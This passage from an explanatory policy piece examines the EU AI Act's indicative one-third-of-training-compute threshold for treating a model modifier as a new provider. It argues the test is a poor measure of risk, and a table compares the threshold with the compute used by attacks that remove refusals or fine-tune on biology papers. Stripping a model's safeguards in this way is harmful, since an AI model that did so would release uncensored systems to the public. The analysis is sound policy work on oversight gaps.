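Regulators also use compute to judge modifications, but at a very different scale. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as documenting how they trained them. Under the European Commission's guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original, though this threshold is only indicative.

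If the modifier trains the same model in the same way, the number of parameters cancels out of the usual compute estimate, so the modifier crosses the threshold only by processing more than a third as many tokens as the original training run. Thinking Machines pretrained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens, so a modifier would have to process more than 15 trillion, whereas the example attack on refusals processes 13.5 million.

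| Model and attack | One third of pretraining compute | Compute for the attack | Threshold divided by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, removing refusals | 2.4 × 10^23 | 6.5 × 10^17 | 370,000 |
| Filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model, 10,000 steps on biology papers | 1.0 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^19 | 870 |
| Inkling, the same number of tokens as in the first row | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 1.1 million |

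An attack that removes safeguards therefore falls far below the threshold. Even a $1 million attack on gpt-oss-120b would stay below it, since that sum rents about 339,000 H100-hours. The threshold is a third of the original training run, or 700,000 H100-hours, which would cost about $2.1 million.

The threshold spares people who make small changes to a model from the full duties of a provider, and most such changes are harmless. But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk, because removing refusals takes almost none. A company that openly published an uncensored version of a frontier model would usually not become its provider under this test. The attack on the 8-billion-parameter model would cross the threshold only if a defence made it require 370,000 times as much compute.
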